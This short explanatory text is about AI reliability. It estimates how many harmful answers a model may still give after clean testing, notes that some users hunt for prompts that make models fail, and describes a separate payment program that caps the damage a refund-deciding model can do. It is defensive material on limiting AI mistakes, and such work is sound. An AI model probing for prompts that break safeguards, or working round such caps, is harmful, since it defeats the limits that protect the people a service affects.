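Training can lower the rate of harmful answers, but it does not guarantee that the rate is zero. If 10,000 independent test conversations contain no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a service with 10 million similar conversations a day would produce 3,000 harmful answers daily. The rate may be higher with real users, because some of them look for prompts that make the model fail.

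A system can rely on a trained model's judgement while a separate program limits the harm from its mistakes. Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide which customers deserve a refund. No schema can define a deserving customer, so the shop has to rely on the model's training and measure how often its decisions are right. The payment program can still refuse any refund above $50 and stop after 100 refunds a day. If every payment goes through that program, the model can't pay out more than $5,000 a day, however bad its decisions are.
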